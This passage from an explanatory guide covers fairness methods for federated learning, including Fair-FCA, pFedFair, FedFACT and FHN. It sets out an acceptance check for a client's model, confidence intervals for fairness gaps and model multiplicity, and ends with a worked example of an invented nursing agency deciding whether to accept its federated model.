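In an artificial example with eight clients, six had similar data and the other two had different data. With γ = 1, the algorithm separated the six from the two. With γ = 0, it grouped a different set of six, the clients whose two demographic groups had identical data, and these included the two it had separated before. Grouping clients can therefore help fairness even when their data seem too different for grouping to help accuracy.

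Fair-FCA's disadvantage is that it has no fairness constraint. Clients choose the fairest cluster model but then train it only for accuracy, so the unfairness of every cluster model can exceed a client's tolerance. With two clusters, Northfield has only two models to choose from, and both may be unfair to men.

In tests on US census data, with one client for each state and one for Puerto Rico, the improvement over IFCA was small. For predicting employment, the equalized-odds gap between racial groups fell from 0.093 to 0.089, and the gap between the sexes fell from 0.058 to 0.057. For predicting income, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.0523 to 0.0516. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. All of these gaps are above 0.05, so a client with that tolerance would not have met it with either method.

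Yang and colleagues also compared Fair-FCA with an earlier version of Zhou and Goel's post-processing method and with EquiFL, one of HetPFL's baselines. They report that Fair-FCA was about as fair as both methods, and sometimes fairer. These comparisons used demographic parity with γ = 0, so clients chose clusters without considering accuracy.

Their other experiments show that federation can help or harm fairness even before anyone adds a constraint. On the employment task, every federated method they tried was fairer than local-only training, including those without a fairness constraint. Most states had few records of employed non-white people, and federation let their models learn from other states' records. On the income task, federation made models more accurate but less fair than local-only training.

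Yang and colleagues use one fairness metric per run, but each client calculates its own score, so Northfield could use the demographic-parity gap in the formula while Ribera used the equalized-odds gap. The server would see only which cluster each had chosen. Both would still share weights with the other clients in their clusters, which might have joined for quite different reasons.

### Choosing between the methods

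Published scores are a poor basis for comparing these methods because the papers measure fairness differently. Suppose one of two groups makes up 60% of a client's applicants, and the model's selection rates for the two groups differ by 0.10. Lei and colleagues would report a disparity of 0.20 for this model, while Zhang and colleagues would report a gap of 0.06. The papers also use datasets with the same names but with different clients and sensitive attributes.

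A more reliable way to narrow the choice is to check whether the client may legally use the sensitive attribute in decisions. If it may, a shared model with local thresholds is a sensible first attempt. This adds no communication, is easy to change, and gives the federation a baseline for more complicated methods. The client could also apply thresholds to a personalised model, including one from a hypernetwork, if that model is accurate but doesn't meet the client's fairness tolerance.

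If the client may not use the attribute in decisions, it needs a method that changes the model itself. pFedFair has the best results compared with local-only training, though only for demographic parity. Last-layer fine-tuning is simpler but did little for fairness on the ECG data. FedFACT is worth considering for a federation with both global and local limits. Fair-FCA makes most sense when clients want somewhat fairer models but have no fixed limit to meet.

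Of the methods here, only FHN has test results for clients that use different fairness metrics. The lack of such tests matters least for corrections after training, because each client makes its own. It matters more for pFedFair and Fair-FCA, where one client's metric can influence the weights that another client receives.

All of these methods need the sensitive attribute in the client's own records. The table shows whether each method also needs it for every new decision, assuming it isn't a model input.

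| Method | Can clients use different metrics? | Data each client needs | Communication | Attribute needed for each decision? | Tested with mixed metrics? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHN | Yes | Labelled records | One model each way per turn | No | Yes, with up to 100 clients |
| Post-processing by linear program | Yes, with no effect on other clients | Labelled records, with enough of each label in each group | Same as FedAvg | Yes | No |
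| Last-layer fine-tuning | Yes, with no effect on other clients | Labelled records, including some for choosing settings | Same as FedAvg | No | No |
| pFedFair | In principle, but metrics may affect the shared model | Labelled records | One model each way per round | No | No |
| FedFACT during training | In principle for local limits; one metric for the global limit | Labelled records | One model each way, plus the global multipliers | No | Not in the main experiments |
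| FedFACT after training | In principle for local limits; one metric for the global limit | Model scores; also base rates for equalized odds | Global multipliers only, once the shared model exists | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Fair-FCA | In principle, when choosing a cluster | Labelled records | K models to each client and one back per round | No | No |

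## Checking each client's model and whether joining helped

No method described so far guarantees that a model will meet its client's fairness tolerance on new people, so each client has to test the model it receives. Published experiments are a poor substitute for that test. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and found that fewer than 10% tested their fairness methods on data from the field concerned. Most papers divided a standard dataset, such as Adult or COMPAS, among artificial clients. Only one paper on group fairness used real federated data both to motivate its method and to test it.

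### An acceptance check in six steps

The client needs labelled records that it has not used to train the model or choose its settings. It can then work through these steps:

1. Measure the fairness gap of the exact model that will make the decisions, using the formula and tolerance on the requirement sheet. If the gap is too large, retrain.
2. Train a model alone under the same fairness constraint, with as many training steps and its own choice of settings. If joining brings no worthwhile gain in accuracy or fairness, leave.
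3. Subtract the model's false positive rate from its true positive rate. If the result is close to zero, reject the model, however fair it looks.
4. Count the people in each group that the metric compares, and calculate a confidence interval for the gap. If the interval extends beyond the tolerance, collect more records or retrain for a smaller gap.
5. Report the common metrics that the client did not choose, and the gaps for other sensitive attributes. If one of them is much worse than under local-only training, find out why before accepting the model.
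6. Repeat the check when the model, the applicants or the federation's membership changes.

The subtraction in step 3 catches models that decide at random and models that give everybody the same prediction, as some of those Carey and colleagues compared with FHN do. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) point out in *Benefits of the Federation?* that random decisions are the ideal case for demographic parity. PUFFLE, a federated method with an adjustable fairness penalty, produces a perfectly fair model with about 50% accuracy in their account when the penalty has nearly all the weight.

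### Who gains by joining

Corbucci and colleagues compared joining a federation with training alone for 20 clients that had different fairness problems. Each client was a US state or territory with up to 20,000 census records for training, and the main task was to predict who earns more than $50,000. They removed records so that ten clients had a large gap between men and women, and the other ten had a large gap between married and unmarried people. In each run, the federation trained one shared model and corrected only one of the two gaps.

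The experiments included three ways to make the shared model fairer. PUFFLE adds a fairness penalty to each client's loss. Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, depending on the person's group and label. FedMinMax focuses training on the group for which the model currently performs worst. For comparison, each client also trained two logistic regression models on its own, one without a fairness constraint and one using Agarwal and colleagues' method to reduce the client's larger gap.

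Joining seemed to help when compared with the unconstrained local models. Clients with a large gap between the sexes consistently ended up with a smaller one, though few clients gained accuracy.

Joining looked much worse when compared with the fair local models, because most clients reduced their gaps more by training alone. But Vermont had a smaller sex gap in all five federated settings, and West Virginia did in four. Utah, South Dakota, Vermont and Wyoming consistently reduced their marital-status gaps by joining. More clients gained accuracy than fairness, and Utah, South Dakota and Wyoming gained both under FedMinMax.

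Many of the differences in fairness were small, so Corbucci and colleagues suggest counting an improvement as a gain only if it exceeds some margin. A client should set that margin before it sees the results.

The clients most likely to gain fairness by joining are probably those whose own models are most biased. Chang and Shokri found a strong correlation between a client's fairness gap when it trained alone and the fairness it gained by joining. Clients whose local models had little bias tended to get a more biased model from the federation, so they have the most reason to doubt that joining will help.

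The effect of correcting the wrong attribute is less clear. Corbucci and colleagues report that a client's gap often grew when the federation did this. But with PUFFLE, they found that clients with a large sex gap gained more when the federation corrected the marital-status gap, and the reverse was true for the other clients. They suggest that the relationship between the two attributes may explain this, and encourage clients to consider federations whose aims differ from their own. A client that tries such a federation would still need to test the model before accepting it.

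They also divided the clients into two clusters by fairness problem and trained a model for each. On the income data, this reduced both gaps and slightly lowered accuracy. On a second task, predicting employment, it helped the cluster that corrected the sex gap but not the one that corrected the marital-status gap. Clustering also requires clients to know their own biases and reveal them.

These experiments used shared models, so they don't measure how often FHN's clients would gain from joining. The local and federated models also used different methods to reduce bias, which may explain part of the difference in their results. A client can avoid this by using the same method for both models.

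*FairFedMed* (2025) made a cleaner comparison with medical images and found the opposite. Three clients trained with the same method, FairLoRA, both alone and together. Federated training consistently raised AUC, by 1–3% on average, both overall and within demographic groups. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so these gains don't show whether the gaps in selection or error rates shrank. The results may differ because image models need more data than a simple model of census records, so other clients' data helps more.

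### A fair average can hide unfair clients

A federation can be fair overall but unfair at individual clients. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) gives an example with three clients on the Adult dataset.

The software library FeDa4Fair creates test data for this problem. It takes a dataset divided among clients and changes the records of a chosen group at each one. Heilmann and colleagues describe two changes, which users can combine: deleting some of the group's records with negative labels, and switching some negative labels to positive. Users can set the probability of each change for each client, or let the software draw it from a normal distribution for a set of clients. They can also target people who belong to two groups, such as African-American women.

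Both changes, as described, raise the group's share of positive labels. If 30 of 100 women have a positive label, deleting half of the other 70 records raises their share from 30% to 46%. If women were behind, this would at first shrink the gap but could later reverse it, so users should check its size and direction afterwards.

Heilmann and colleagues used the library to prepare twelve datasets from US census records, Dutch census records and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In some versions of each source, clients differ in which attribute has the largest gap, and in others they differ in which group has it. There are separate versions for a few dozen large clients and for a larger number of small ones. In one version of the US data, with 51 large clients, sex had the larger gap at 22 clients and race at 29.

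They trained shared models on this version with ordinary FedAvg, PUFFLE and Reweighing, and set the last two to correct only the sex gap. They then compared the results with local models that had no fairness constraint:

| Shared model | Sex gap compared with local models | Race gap compared with local models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | Larger at most clients | Larger at most clients |
| PUFFLE | Smaller at every client | Generally larger, though smaller at a few |
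| Reweighing | Smaller at every client | Generally larger, though smaller at a few |

At many clients whose main fairness problem was race, the shared model trained with PUFFLE or Reweighing was less fair by race than a local model trained without any attempt at fairness. Reporting only the sex gap would have hidden this, because both methods looked successful by that measure at every client. Alaska and Vermont were among the few clients where the sex and race gaps both shrank.

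The largest gap can also move from one group to another. When the data distinguished five racial groups, federated training slightly improved the overall race gap, but "Others", a small category, became the group with the largest gap at more clients. In the Dutch data, the largest gap tended to shift to divorced people, the smallest group. A client should therefore record which group has the largest gap as well as its size.

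The choice of metric also affects which attribute looks like the larger problem. In North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wyoming, it was sex by demographic parity but race by equalized odds. If those clients had reported only the metric they chose, nobody would have seen the other problem.

### How many people the check needs

A measured gap can be inside the tolerance by luck. For demographic parity with two groups, a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

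gap ± 1.96 × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. Suppose a model selects 37% of 1,800 younger applicants and 32% of 600 older ones. The gap is 0.05, and the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. With a tenth as many people in each group, the margin would be 0.14 instead of 0.04, too wide to tell whether the gap is within a tolerance of 0.10. Checking equalized odds requires a larger sample because it also splits each group by true label.

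*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of interval if the group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected. For smaller counts, it uses a Bayesian method that adds one to each of the four counts, simulates many pairs of selection rates that fit the data, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps between them. For example, if a model selects 2 of 12 people in one group and 400 of 1,000 others, the group's true selection rate could plausibly be from 35 percentage points lower than the others' to 5 points higher.

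In tests on 20 random splits of COMPAS, a fixed limit of 0.1 would have flagged the model as unfair to one small group in about half of the splits. Under the interval method, the data did not establish a gap in any of the splits. In their FedFACT experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead avoided small samples by dividing COMPAS between only two clients, so that each had enough people to estimate its local gap.

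Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for their test to detect discrimination. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject at least nine people in a group of ten before the test detected a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the model rejects all of them.

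Their test is designed to find evidence of unfairness, so a model can pass just because the sample is small. An acceptance check should instead require evidence that the model is fair. The client should accept the model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and wait if the sample is too small to show this. Ferrara and colleagues also urge auditors to report every metric they tested.

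### Equally accurate models can treat people differently

Retraining a model from a different random start can produce similar accuracy but different decisions about individuals. Researchers call a set of models with similar accuracy a Rashomon set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines three versions for a federation, which differ in whose data are used to judge whether models are similarly accurate.

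Their example has three clients and allows accuracy to differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. The table adapts it by treating one of their models as the baseline and comparing the other two, A and B, with it:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | |
| Difference between A and baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Difference between B and baseline | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

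- The global set uses the weighted average, so it includes A but not B. Client 3 would be told that A is near-equal, although on its own data the difference is too large.
- The agreement-based set includes a model if it is within the limit at a chosen share of clients. A qualifies if the federation requires two of the three clients to agree, but neither model qualifies if all three must.
- Each client's individual set uses only its own data. Client 1 can choose A, client 2 can choose A or B, and client 3 can choose neither.

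A client can look for a fairer model in its individual set. It measures each model's fairness gap on validation data, picks the model with the smallest gap, and then measures that model's gap again on records it has not used before.

Heilmann and colleagues tried the selection step with 50 models from the global set, at five clients in each of two census datasets. Demographic parity varied considerably between models that were almost equally accurate across the federation. At four of the five clients in the Dutch data, the fairest model was nearly as accurate as the most accurate one, but at the fifth client the fairest model was the least accurate of the 50.

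However, the gaps on the Dutch data were roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so none of these models would have met a tolerance of 0.05. Choosing among near-equal models can help when they are already close to the limit, but it can't replace a fairness constraint in training.

It is also slow. Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 candidates for each setting, which took nearly three hours for the census data and ten hours for images of digits, even with very small networks. One FHN run on Adult took about 20 minutes, so 50 runs would take about 17 hours. Saving a client's model at several points late in one run might be faster. Heilmann and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

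They studied only shared models, and describe personalisation methods such as FHN as complementary. A client with its own model could still measure what they call ambiguity, the share of people for whom at least one model that performs about as well as the baseline would reverse the baseline's decision. For those people, the outcome depends partly on an arbitrary choice between models, so a client could send their applications to a human reviewer.

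### Calder decides whether to accept its model

Calder, the invented nursing agency, wants demographic parity between applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over, with a tolerance of 0.10. It has two sets of labelled records that it did not use in training, each with 1,800 younger and 600 older applicants.

On the first set, the model from FHN's server selects 41% of younger applicants and 29% of older ones. The gap of 0.12 is too large, so Calder trains the model further on its own data under its own constraint. It also trains a fair model from scratch without the federation, and measures both on the second set:

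| Result | Federated model after further training | Model trained alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate, under 50 | 37% | 36% |
| Selection rate, 50 and over | 32% | 31% |
| Demographic-parity gap by age (95% interval) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) |
| Accuracy | 76.8% | 73.4% |
| True positive rate minus false positive rate | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Equalized-odds gap by age | 0.08 | 0.09 |
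| Demographic-parity gap by sex | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Both models meet the tolerance, even at the upper end of the interval. Neither is a constant or random predictor, and rejecting everyone would be only 61% accurate. The federated model is 3.4 points more accurate than the local model, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 5.0 points. It is right about 221 applicants whom the local model gets wrong, and wrong about 139 whom the local model gets right. Calder had decided in advance that a gain of at least one point would justify joining, so the federated model passes this step too.

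The federated model looks less fair on the metrics Calder did not choose. It selects 68% of qualified younger applicants but 60% of qualified older ones. It also selects 37% of women and 31% of men. The ratio of men's rate to women's is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but the test set has only 400 men, so the true sex gap could be from 1 to 11 percentage points. Calder reports both results and plans to measure the sex gap again when it has more male applicants.

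Calder accepts the model. The same results would not be good enough for a tolerance of 0.05, because the interval extends to 0.09. If the local model had been just as accurate, Calder would have had little reason to stay in the federation.

After that, Calder can check selection rates by age and sex every few months without new labels. It needs a new labelled sample to recheck accuracy and error rates, for example when it starts recruiting for a different kind of job. Because Calder uses its own copy of the model, its decisions don't change straight away when another client joins or leaves. But if the server retrains the hypernetwork and Calder takes a new model from it, Calder has to repeat the whole check, including the comparison with training alone.
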